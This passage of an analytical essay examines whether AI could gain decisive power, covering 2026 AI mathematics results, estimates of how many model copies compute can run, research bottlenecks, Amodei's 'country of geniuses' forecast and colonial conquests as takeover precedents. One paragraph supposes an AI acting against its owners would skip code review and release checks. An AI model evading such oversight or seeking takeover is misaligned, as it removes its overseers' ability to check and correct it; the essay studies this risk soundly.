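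A list of discoveries that several people made independently can't show how common such discoveries are, because it leaves out everything that only one person found. Merton answered that many discoveries look unique only because other researchers gave up when they heard that someone had got there first. His account also allowed for genius. Lord Kelvin reported at least 32 cases in which others had independently found what he had found. Merton concluded that a great scientist's discoveries would have been made without him, but that it would have taken many lesser scientists to make them.

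It has also become harder for one person to do the work of many. The economist Benjamin Jones attributes this to what he calls the burden of knowledge. Each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new, but lifespans are not growing as fast. People can study longer or specialize, and specialists need partners who know the rest. Jones (2009) found in American patent records that inventors' age at first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade and their team size by about 17%.

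This burden exists because every person has to learn everything from scratch, whereas each copy of a model starts with everything the model has learned. An AI could therefore know many specialities at once, which no human scientist can do now.

### Why discovery seldom becomes power

Even someone who makes a discovery nobody else would have made will struggle to keep the benefits, because others can easily copy a published idea. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the American economy kept only about 2.2% of the value they created between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices. He based the estimate on profits, which should have risen with productivity if innovators had kept most of the value, but rose far less.

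Richard Trevithick, whom Patel uses as an example, kept even less. Cornish mine owners in the 1790s wanted to burn less fuel and avoid the payments that James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton demanded under their steam engine patent. *An idiot's guide to the life and death of Richard Trevithick* (Deacon, 2020) explains that Trevithick's high-pressure engine was lighter and more compact because it needed no separate condenser and worked with a smaller cylinder. It drove a rolling mill, a barge and the first steam dredger, according to *Richard Trevithick*, a short biography by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

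Trevithick struggled to find backers, and his London business went bankrupt in 1811. He spent a decade in South America, where his mining and railway plans failed. He had to borrow his fare home from one of the Stephensons, the family that grew rich from railways, according to Lemoi's *Richard Trevithick*. Parliament refused him a pension in 1828. He died five years later, and the men in his workshop paid for his funeral.

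Watt profited much more from steam. He had a capable business partner and a patent that the courts enforced until 1800, so he could charge others for using his idea for decades. The difference between the two men had little to do with engineering skill. Inventors profit by excluding others from using their ideas, which usually requires a law or a secret. Even with that protection, Watt gained only wealth, which is far from control over a country.

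### The Stone Age genius and the Manhattan Project

Grace makes a broader argument about individual intelligence by comparing two imaginary people. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob is an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks, furniture and electronics from across the oceans. Most of what Bob can do comes from the intelligence of other people, who shared their discoveries and passed them on. Bob also lives among people who are much better at coordinating. He has banks and instant messaging, while Alice might attend an occasional meeting of several tribes. Geniuses today live much as Bob does, so Grace concludes that individual intelligence is not the main source of human power.

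An AI as clever as one person, but without access to what society has accumulated, should therefore achieve about as much as Alice. Full access would help it enormously, but Grace thinks that being cleverer than everyone else would still bring less than people expect. Most people sell their labour and use the income to buy a small share of what society has produced. Someone twice as clever as any other human could buy a larger share, but they would not have technology that was twice as good, because one person adds almost nothing to the total.

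The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann among them. Grace allows that it might have taken twice as many person-years without certain people, but suspects that they were organisers more than scientists. By this reckoning, people who expect a mind slightly better than a human one to invent better weapons by itself are wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand. An AI would have to be on the scale of a society to achieve what a society can.

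Most of those hundred thousand people built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. The project is therefore good evidence that thinking cannot replace industry, since a mind equal to all its scientists would still have needed the plants. It is weaker evidence about how much thinking a bomb required.

Grace guesses that AI systems will draw on shared knowledge better than people do, which could undo much of this argument. Grace thinks they may also coordinate better, in which case they could compete with humans at least as well as the usual argument from individual intelligence suggests. They would find it harder to get knowledge that nobody has written down. People pick up customs by living among others, and a factory embodies know-how that even its owner may be unable to explain. AI systems could probably learn much of this if people gave them the same opportunities.

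Grace also makes an exception for fields where success depends on a few of the best people. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve a 10. The first AI to solve a 10 would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it would surpass all of humanity at solving hard problems.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Models crossed that line in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the conjecture implies that many optimisation problems stay intractable even if we only want an answer slightly better than a standard method gives. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found that OpenAI's proof relied on a bizarre new construction, and that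 the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, had certified the proof before any human understood it.

The same week, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented an algorithm discovered by Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network. The textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps, and decades of research had produced only slight improvements. The new algorithm lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995, which many researchers had thought impossible.

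Claude's algorithm adapts a method for multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity that Arnold Schönhage found in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. The discovery therefore depended partly on picking the right tool from a literature more than forty years old. The burden of knowledge makes such searches hard for people, and Grace expected AI to be good at them.

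OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the best figures on the size of the effort. The problem was whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In September a group of about 10,000 agents working at once proved that they can, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent one another 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Speaking 150 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, one person would need more than 5,000 years to say that much. OpenAI also helped the agents by using its coding tool Codex to gather the most useful ideas from different groups and pass them on.

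This result supports Grace's view that very large achievements take something like a society. But this society worked for less than four days and ran on one company's computers. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", which many companies could afford. A smaller group of nearly 100 agents settled a related question, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. If someone can rent a society-sized mind for a week, Grace's requirement is a much smaller obstacle than it seemed in 2022, at least for problems like these proofs, which thinking alone can solve without plants like those of the Manhattan Project.

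### Who gained power from the results

The models themselves have gained no visible power. Grace predicted that AI systems would probably not receive wages and that the proceeds of their work would go to their owners, which has been right so far.

Everyone else got the theorems and algorithms, because the companies published them. By 17 November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) had presented a different fast algorithm for 3SUM and extended the approach to related problems. Keeping the original algorithm secret would have given Anthropic little practical advantage anyway. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, and the original algorithm's extra work could easily cancel that out.

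The owners mainly gained prestige. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the $1 million prize for the fluid problem. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Prestige can help a company recruit. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that some mathematicians were already leaving universities for technology companies and AI start-ups.

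No company stayed ahead for long. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used its models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Within days Anthropic released a proof of another famous conjecture, that VP and VNP are different, which means roughly that some algebraic formulas have no short method of calculation. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Something similar happened in July, when an Anthropic model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that one of OpenAI's internal models had independently found essentially the same counterexample.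 These are multiple discoveries of the kind Merton described, but they came days or hours apart.

The companies did gain power over individual researchers. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, worked on equations of fluid flow for almost a year, using both Claude and Codex, before they made a breakthrough on 15 August. On 1 September, OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two famous problems. It set its agents to work and had its own result on a closely related problem by 5 September. Buckmaster published an account of his dealings with OpenAI, and Willison reports that Buckmaster asked whether the company had trained the model on the drafts he had put into Codex. OpenAI denies that anyone looked at the pair's work, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

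Specialists in other fields now face the same kind of race. In September Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an expert on the unique games conjecture, got messages from friends warning that OpenAI might have proved it and urging him to release any results of his own. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists then rushed to publish a milestone result. Knowing a subject better than anyone else used to protect a researcher from competitors for years, but a company with enough computing power can now overtake such a person in a few days, even with only a rumour to go on.

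That is still power over careers and credit, and the companies gave most of the knowledge away. A discovery could bring more power if its owner kept it secret and could use it against others. Anthropic and OpenAI are already withholding the methods behind the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026. The atomic bomb, the obvious precedent for a decisive secret, gave the United States a monopoly for only four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and that monopoly belonged to the government rather than to the physicists.

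## How many copies an AI can run, and how fast

OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working on the fluid problem within days of hearing a rumour. No university could have found 10,000 more specialists in that time, because human expertise is slow to reproduce. A career is perhaps 100,000 working hours (50 years of 2,000 hours each), and one person has to work them in sequence. Experts can pass on what they know only through years of teaching, and much of von Neumann's skill was lost when he died.

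A model's owner needs only more chips to run another copy, so the number of copies depends on how many chips the owner has and how much computing power each copy uses.

### Estimating the number from the training run

The computers that train a model can also run it, so the size of the training run gives a first estimate. Let N be the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights, and D the number of tokens in the training data. To generate one token, a computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N counts only those.) During training the computer also has to work out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about another 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND in total. If the owner used the same computers for the same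 length of time to run the model instead, they could generate:

6ND / 2N = 3D tokens

The model's size, N, cancels out, so the result does not depend on it. With 20 trillion tokens of training data, the computers could generate 60 trillion.

To convert tokens into workers, we need to know how many tokens equal a year of human work. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, uses a human thinking speed of about 380 words a minute. That is about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 72 million in a year of 300 working days. At that rate, 60 trillion tokens equal about 830,000 years of human work. If the training took three months, the same computers could do the work of more than 3 million people at once.

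Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, estimated a far larger number in 2022. His *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity by outnumbering it, provided they worked together. His figures came from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing future AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ operations and that running it would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, about 300 million years, or several hundred million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

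The two estimates differ mainly in how much training they assume for a model of a given size. At human thinking speed, a model that needs 10¹⁴ operations a second would have about 6 trillion parameters. Training it with 10³⁰ operations would use about 28 quadrillion tokens, 1,400 times as many as in the first estimate. Karnofsky also assumes that the copies run around the clock, so his figure rises above a billion if we count in years of 300 eight-hour days.

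Nobody has 28 quadrillion tokens of good text, so most of that training would have to come from practice. Developers already do some of this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens whatever led to success. Practice increases the computing used in training without increasing the computing needed to generate each token afterwards, so it raises the number of copies. If a developer uses as much computing for practice as for text, the first estimate doubles to about 1.7 million worker-years.

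### Why the same chips can hold very different numbers of workers

Other changes since 2022 lower the count. Models now reason at length before they answer. On software tasks that take a person about an hour, Epoch AI found that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. A person thinking for an hour uses about 30,000 by the same reckoning. If a model needs 3.3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person, the 830,000 worker-years fall to between 25,000 and 250,000.

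Long contexts reduce the number further. A model's context is everything it can refer to while working, such as its instructions, the files it has opened and its earlier reasoning. The computer stores a record of the context in memory and rereads it for every new token, so an agent deep into a large project uses much more of the computer's capacity per token than a chatbot answering a short question.

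Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how fast the 3.4 million chips of Nvidia's newest types that existed at the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with freely available weights. Those chips made up about 40% of the relevant computing power in the world. The table converts the speeds into numbers of workers, first at the human thinking rate of 240,000 tokens a day and then at 8 million, the top of the range for GPT-5.

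| Context (tokens) | Output per second | Workers at 240,000 tokens a day | Workers at 8 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 7.2 billion | 220 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 2.2 billion | 65 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 180 million | 5.4 million |

The largest number is more than 1,300 times the smallest, although the chips and the model are the same in every row. Coding agents use about 25,000 tokens of context on average, so the middle row is probably the best guide to them. But an agent that has to keep a long, complicated plan in context would be closer to the bottom row. Any single figure for how many copies the world's computers can run therefore depends on several choices about what counts as a worker.

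Estimates for actual companies vary for the same reason. In October 2025 Epoch AI put OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. That is enough for 80 million workers at human thinking speed, but only 2.4 million to 24 million if each worker needs as many tokens as GPT-5 used on the software tasks. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a similar figure of 6.8 million, but this is a coincidence, because it covers the whole world in early 2026 and allows each worker 57.6 million tokens a month, nearly ten times the human thinking rate.

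OpenAI has also kept adding chips. The 2025 estimate assumed that it ran models on the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put OpenAI's total at the end of that year at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, and found that roughly half of its computing in 2025 went to running models. By the same method, half of the year-end total would support about 13 million workers.

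These worker counts apply only to tasks that the models can already do. Even so, they are small compared with the world's labour force of several billion, though they far exceed the number of people in some important fields. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that only thousands to tens of thousands of researchers have produced the recent progress in AI. An owner who put a few million capable copies to work on AI research would have hundreds of times as many researchers as the whole field.

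The number of copies could also grow much faster than any human population. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to run a given model to rise about 3.4-fold a year, or almost 40-fold over three years. But demand has been growing about tenfold a year, so an owner who wants millions of copies for a private project has to turn away customers. Growth may also slow. The leading companies have expanded partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that once their share is large, they can grow only as fast as the world builds chips.

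### How fast one copy works

In spring 2026 the leading models generated about 30 to 60 tokens a second for each user. People think at about 8 tokens a second by Epoch AI's measure, so a copy was roughly four to seven times faster, and it needed no sleep. A copy that generates 50 tokens a second all year produces as many tokens as 22 human workers, and would do the equivalent of a 100,000-hour career in about two years.

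An AI that writes faster than a person does not always finish a task sooner. At 50 tokens a second, GPT-5 would have needed between half an hour and five and a half hours for the software tasks that took people an hour. It had to write so much more along the way that its speed advantage could disappear.

Adding copies of a model is easier than making each copy faster, because a model has to generate its tokens in order and the chips must read its weights from memory at every step. Hundreds of copies can share each read. In an idealised calculation for a rack of 72 chips, Epoch AI found that generating 1,000 tokens would take about 0.87 seconds for a single user and 1.3 seconds for each of 870 users at once. Running one copy instead of 870 would therefore make it only 50% faster. Better chips and smaller models can raise the speed, but buying more of the same racks mostly adds copies.

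### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. Suppose that a fraction p of a job can run s times faster and the rest cannot speed up at all. The whole job then runs faster by:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 80% of a research project is thinking and an AI does that part 100 times faster, the whole project runs 1 / (0.2 + 0.008) ≈ 4.8 times faster. A project that used to take 100 days would still take almost 21, including 20 for the part the AI could not speed up. Making the AI a million times faster would save less than one more day.

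| Share of the job that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | No limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Once an AI is fast, its owner gains far more by increasing the share of the job it can do than by making it faster. For an AI that works at 100 times human speed, raising that share from 80% to 99% increases the speedup for the whole job from about 5 times to about 50 times.

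The law describes how long one job takes, but not how many jobs can run at once. A drug trial that follows patients for two years takes two years however clever its designers are, but with enough money and patients they could run a hundred trials at the same time. The slow share of the work may also shrink when thinking is fast and plentiful. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments limit the pace, AI can compare earlier results with competing hypotheses on a scale no person could manage, and so design a better next experiment. If researchers learned twice as much from each experiment, they would need about half as many.

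### Why a thousand times more researchers do less than a thousand times more

Adding researchers to a field brings diminishing returns, because some repeat one another's work and others have to wait for results they need. The best ideas also tend to attract people first, which leaves less promising ones for those who come later. Economists often describe this by assuming that research output rises with the number of researchers n raised to a power below 1:

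output ∝ n^λ, with λ < 1

If a laboratory replaces its 1,000 researchers with a million AI copies of equal ability, its workforce grows 1,000 times. If the exponent λ is 0.5, output rises by a factor of the square root of 1,000, or about 32. If λ is 0.75, output rises by a factor of about 178. Nobody knows the right exponent for AI research, and it makes a large difference at this scale.

Speed does not have this drawback, provided everything else in the laboratory can keep up. Suppose the owner could run 100,000 copies at ten times normal speed instead of a million at normal speed. The total amount of thinking would be the same, but with λ at 0.5, output would be 10 × √100 = 100 times that of the original laboratory, about three times what the million slower copies would achieve. The faster copies achieve more because they do less of their work in parallel, where it is more likely to overlap,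 and each can learn from its last result before starting on the next idea.

The exponent for copies might be higher than for people, because copies can read one another's notes immediately, as the agents on the fluid problem did. It might also be lower, because copies of one model may all think of the same approach first, while people with different training tend to try different things. An owner can give the copies different instructions so that they try different approaches, but can't know in advance how well that will work.

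### Bottlenecks in software

Programming should be a favourable case, since nearly all the work happens on a computer. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Those who adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work unsupervised, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 180% more sets of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

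MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, reported in September that developers describe doing in minutes what used to take a whole day. Demirer and colleagues explain that this can still produce little more finished software because someone has to review the code, combine it with other people's and decide that the product is ready. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, so customers may be a further bottleneck, or the extra apps may not be very good.

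The economists estimated the elasticity of substitution between code and human effort, which measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. A value near zero means that each is nearly useless without the other. Their estimate was 0.25, which is low. In the simplest model with that value, where code and human review matter equally at the start, unlimited code raises output by only 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26) if the amount of review stays the same.

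The estimate describes the tools and working habits of 2022 to 2026, when people did most of the reviewing. An agent that could review code as well as a person would remove that bottleneck, and some later step would become the new one. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where an agent's work might reach its users in fewer steps.

OpenAI's researchers work with more agents than most programmers do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June the heaviest 1% of its users ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, across several agents at once. But people still intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and OpenAI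 expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' effort. OpenAI also says computing power is a limit. Copies that do AI research need chips both to run and to do experiments, so running more copies leaves fewer chips for each experiment.

Outsiders cannot easily check how much all this speeds up AI research as a whole. Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR extensive access to assess this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

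### Bottlenecks in science

In the natural sciences, researchers often have to wait for laboratory work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with data on 15 million exchanges with Google's Gemini models. The scientists said that AI saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But for 41%, the backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, *Scientific American*). The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so keen users of AI may be overrepresented.

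Among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but a biologist testing a prediction about a protein has to make the protein and try it in a living system. James Zou, a Stanford scientist who builds automated laboratories, told Hall that so far they can handle mainly certain chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder.

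A randomized trial found a similar pattern in social science, where most of the work needs no laboratory. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that the company gave 400 researchers access to its coding agent. Half a year later, these researchers had begun 14% more empirical studies than those in a control group, but they had finished no more papers for journals or preprint sites. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a survey, because the researchers who got the agent were no keener on AI than the rest. But six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still produce some.

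Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimated how much AI could increase scientific output, using a classification of 207,000 research sessions, a survey and an economic model. According to a Korean summary by Park (2026), output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with AI's current abilities, and could rise 15- to 16-fold if AI took over every non-physical step. The study presents these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. Under Amdahl's law, a ceiling of 16 would mean that about 6% of the work stayed at human speed. Biology and chemistry would gain less because so much of their work happens at the bench, according to Radar Digital. Gathering data takes up 29% of scientists' research time but accounts for only about 12% of the sessions.

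Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, report that 98% of the academics they surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The respondents had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were not a neutral sample. Even if they are right, a field can speed up and still move far more slowly than the AI does. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) predicts that when reasoning is abundant, the hard part will be choosing which of many plausible ideas deserve laboratory time.

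### A country of geniuses that has to wait

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made the best-known forecast of what many fast copies could do. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. The resources used to train it could run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting 10 to 100 times faster than a human. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, though he does not think that choice is inevitable.

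The number of copies is the least doubtful part of this forecast, since Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI had already reached several million in 2025. The speed is less certain, because the leading models of spring 2026 were still below Amodei's range, and long reasoning could cancel out their speed advantage over humans. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid progress in AI, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That would first require large improvements in efficiency.

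Amodei accepts in his definition that the physical world, or the software an AI works with, may respond too slowly for the AI to use its full speed. He and those who expect experiments and institutions to set the pace therefore differ mainly over how much of the important work involves waiting. Amodei points out that an AI could take control of existing robots and speed up the design of new ones, and that people already get a great deal done through others they have never met. For ordinary software and scientific work, the evidence from 2026 favours those who expect a slower pace.

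It is weaker evidence about a takeover, because some of the measured bottlenecks might not apply to one. Cells grow at their own rate and factories take time to build, whoever is in charge. But code review and release approval take time because people want to check the work. An AI acting against its owners' wishes would try to avoid those checks, and a politician or executive using AI to seize power might order the staff to skip them. The 30% rise in releases therefore measures how much faster software companies work with their usual safeguards, and we can't infer from it how fast an AI could work without them.

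How quickly people can respond also matters. Amodei asks readers to imagine a national security adviser facing a country that can take ten mental steps for every one of theirs. That country could not make a new weapon ten times faster if most of the work were construction and testing. But breaking into a computer network involves much less waiting, and officials would still need to read the reports, meet and agree on a response.

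## How conquerors with small forces won, and where they stopped

Small forces have sometimes beaten far larger ones before the larger side could organise a response. In the early sixteenth century, Spanish and Portuguese commanders with a few hundred or a thousand men defeated states with millions of subjects. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at AI Impacts, argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that these conquests show how an AI with only modest advantages could take over the world. Whether the conquests support his argument depends on how the conquerors won, and historians have changed their minds about that.

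### Cortés in Mexico, 1519 to 1521

In 1519 the Aztec Empire dominated central Mexico from Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000 people. The Aztecs usually left defeated rulers in place and collected tribute from them. This was cheaper than keeping garrisons, but it meant that many cities resented the Aztecs and still had their own leaders and soldiers.

Hernán Cortés landed that spring with about 500 men. He had defied the governor of Cuba, who had sent him, and probably faced execution if he went back. In August he marched inland with 300 Spaniards, 50 warriors from the Totonac people of the coast, 200 porters and 17 horses, according to an article from *Military History* magazine on HistoryNet (2007). He reached Tlaxcala, a confederacy that had resisted the Aztecs for nearly six decades. His horsemen attacked a small party of Tlaxcalans, and the confederacy's army attacked him.

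The Spaniards had steel swords, crossbows, light cannon and harquebuses, early muskets that took about a minute and a half to load. The Tlaxcalans had disciplined troops and obsidian blades that were sharper than steel but more fragile. After several days of fighting, 50 of the 300 Spaniards were dead and most of the others were wounded. Their porters could have carried only enough ammunition for 7 to 12 hours of hard fighting. The Tlaxcalans could have finished off the Spaniards by surrounding them for a short time.

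Instead, Tlaxcala's ruling council stopped the war. One reason was a rivalry between two of Tlaxcala's four kings, one of whom withdrew his troops while the other's son was still attacking. The larger reason was that the Aztecs had encircled Tlaxcala and were winning over or conquering its allies. The Tlaxcalans had also seen Spanish guns and crossbows break up their ranks. In Mexican warfare, an army usually won by breaking the enemy's line and pouring through the gap. The Spaniards could open gaps but had too few men to exploit them, while the Tlaxcalans had tens of thousands.

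Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November. In the traditional account, he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for months. The historian Matthew Restall rejects nearly all of this in his book *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, according to Cañizares-Esguerra's 2019 review of it. Restall argues that Moctezuma was not a prisoner and kept the Spaniards in his palaces as curiosities, much as he kept animals in his zoo.

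In May 1520 Cortés went back to the coast, defeated about 900 Spaniards who had come to arrest him, and took the survivors into his army. But the men he had left in the Aztec capital massacred nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. At the end of June the Spaniards fled by night and lost hundreds of men. The American Historical Association's *The Reconquest of Mexico* describes how they had to pay for food and water with their remaining gold even near their ally Tlaxcala, until its chiefs came to assure them the alliance still held.

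The siege of Tenochtitlan lasted from May to 13 August 1521. Restall estimates in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers. About 1,000 Spaniards were present at the end, which implies an army of more than 100,000. Most of the attackers were Nahuas, who spoke the same language as the Aztecs, and many had been Aztec subjects.

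Cortés did not control this army. In late June the defenders captured 68 Spaniards and executed them on top of the main temple, and tens of thousands of his allies went home. The allies came back in July, when the defenders were retreating.

Restall argues that after the victory Mexico was still far from being under Spanish control, and that Tlaxcala and Texcoco were the cities best placed to dominate the region. Spanish captains fought there for another 26 years, with armies that were still mostly indigenous. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the allies had expected a different outcome because, in their experience, a dominant city took tribute and left local politics and religion alone. Spain was instead building an empire that it ruled directly, though Tlaxcala kept some autonomy for the rest of the century.

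### Pizarro in Peru, from 1532

The Inca Empire was larger than the Aztec one, but it had just been through a civil war. World History Encyclopedia's *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire* attributes the death of the emperor Wayna Qhapaq in 1528 to a European disease that had spread south ahead of the Europeans. Two of his sons, Huáscar and Atahualpa, then fought over the succession. Osprey Publishing's *The Inca Civil War* says that Atahualpa raised 60,000 warriors from the provinces around Quito, and that subject peoples such as the Cañari had to choose sides. The Incas had conquered many of these peoples only recently, and EBSCO's *Pizarro Conquers the Incas in Peru* notes that they were restless.

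Francisco Pizarro reached the town of Cajamarca in November 1532 with 168 men. Atahualpa, who had just won the Inca civil war, was nearby with an army of about 80,000. He had known of the Spaniards' movements and could have ambushed them in the mountains, but he let them come. On 16 November, the Spaniards ambushed him in the town square, seized him and massacred his guards, according to Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest*.

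No large indigenous army helped the Spaniards at Cajamarca, so their victory there is better evidence than Tenochtitlan of what a few men could do by themselves with horses, steel and surprise. But they won by capturing one man whom everyone else obeyed, and most of his 80,000 soldiers never fought.

Atahualpa's subjects kept obeying his orders while he was Pizarro's captive. Pizarro took a huge ransom in gold and silver, had Atahualpa killed in 1533, and entered Cuzco, the capital, with the support of Atahualpa's enemies. Weapons and Warfare's *Spanish Conquest of Peru, 1532* describes how Pizarro set Inca leaders against one another and then put a ruler he chose on the throne.

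The arrangement broke down in 1536, when the new emperor, Manco Inca, besieged Cuzco. HistoryNet counts 196 Spaniards and about 500 Cañari and Chachapoya allies inside. TheCollector's *The Inca Empire* says Manco had more than 100,000 troops and the siege lasted nearly a year. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the city. Manco withdrew to the mountains, where an independent Inca state survived until 1572.

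### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean, 1506 to 1515

The Portuguese reached India by sea in 1498. In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque helped their king plan to capture the ports that controlled the Indian Ocean's trade. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Europeans, according to Kokotajlo, and he got more support from home than the Spanish conquerors did. His opponents had gunpowder too, and in several battles they had more cannon.

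Goa, on India's west coast, belonged to the Muslim sultanate of Bijapur. Timoja, a Hindu privateer, suggested that Albuquerque attack it and contributed ships and men. Albuquerque took the city early in 1510, lost it within months and recaptured it in November. In 1511 he sailed to Malacca, which controlled the strait between India and China, with about 900 Portuguese and 300 Indian auxiliaries. Portuguese writers put the defenders at 20,000 or more. Chinese merchants with grievances against the sultan lent Albuquerque boats, and the city fell in August.

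Albuquerque had not completed the plan by 1513, although Kokotajlo writes that he had. His attack on Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea, failed that year, so spices could still reach Egypt by the old route. He did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515.

By then Portugal held a chain of forts and harbours, and it made merchants buy passes to sail between them. The military historian Bret Devereaux argues that the pass system worked only because no other ships in the region could beat Portuguese warships. That advantage ended a short way inland, where states such as Bijapur carried on much as before.

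### Clive at Plassey, 1757

Robert Clive worked for the East India Company, a British trading company with its own army. In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, seized the company's settlement at Calcutta. The company sent Clive, who recaptured it and then joined a plot against the nawab. Bengali bankers and courtiers wanted a new ruler, and Mir Jafar, who commanded a large part of the nawab's army, agreed to change sides in return for the throne.

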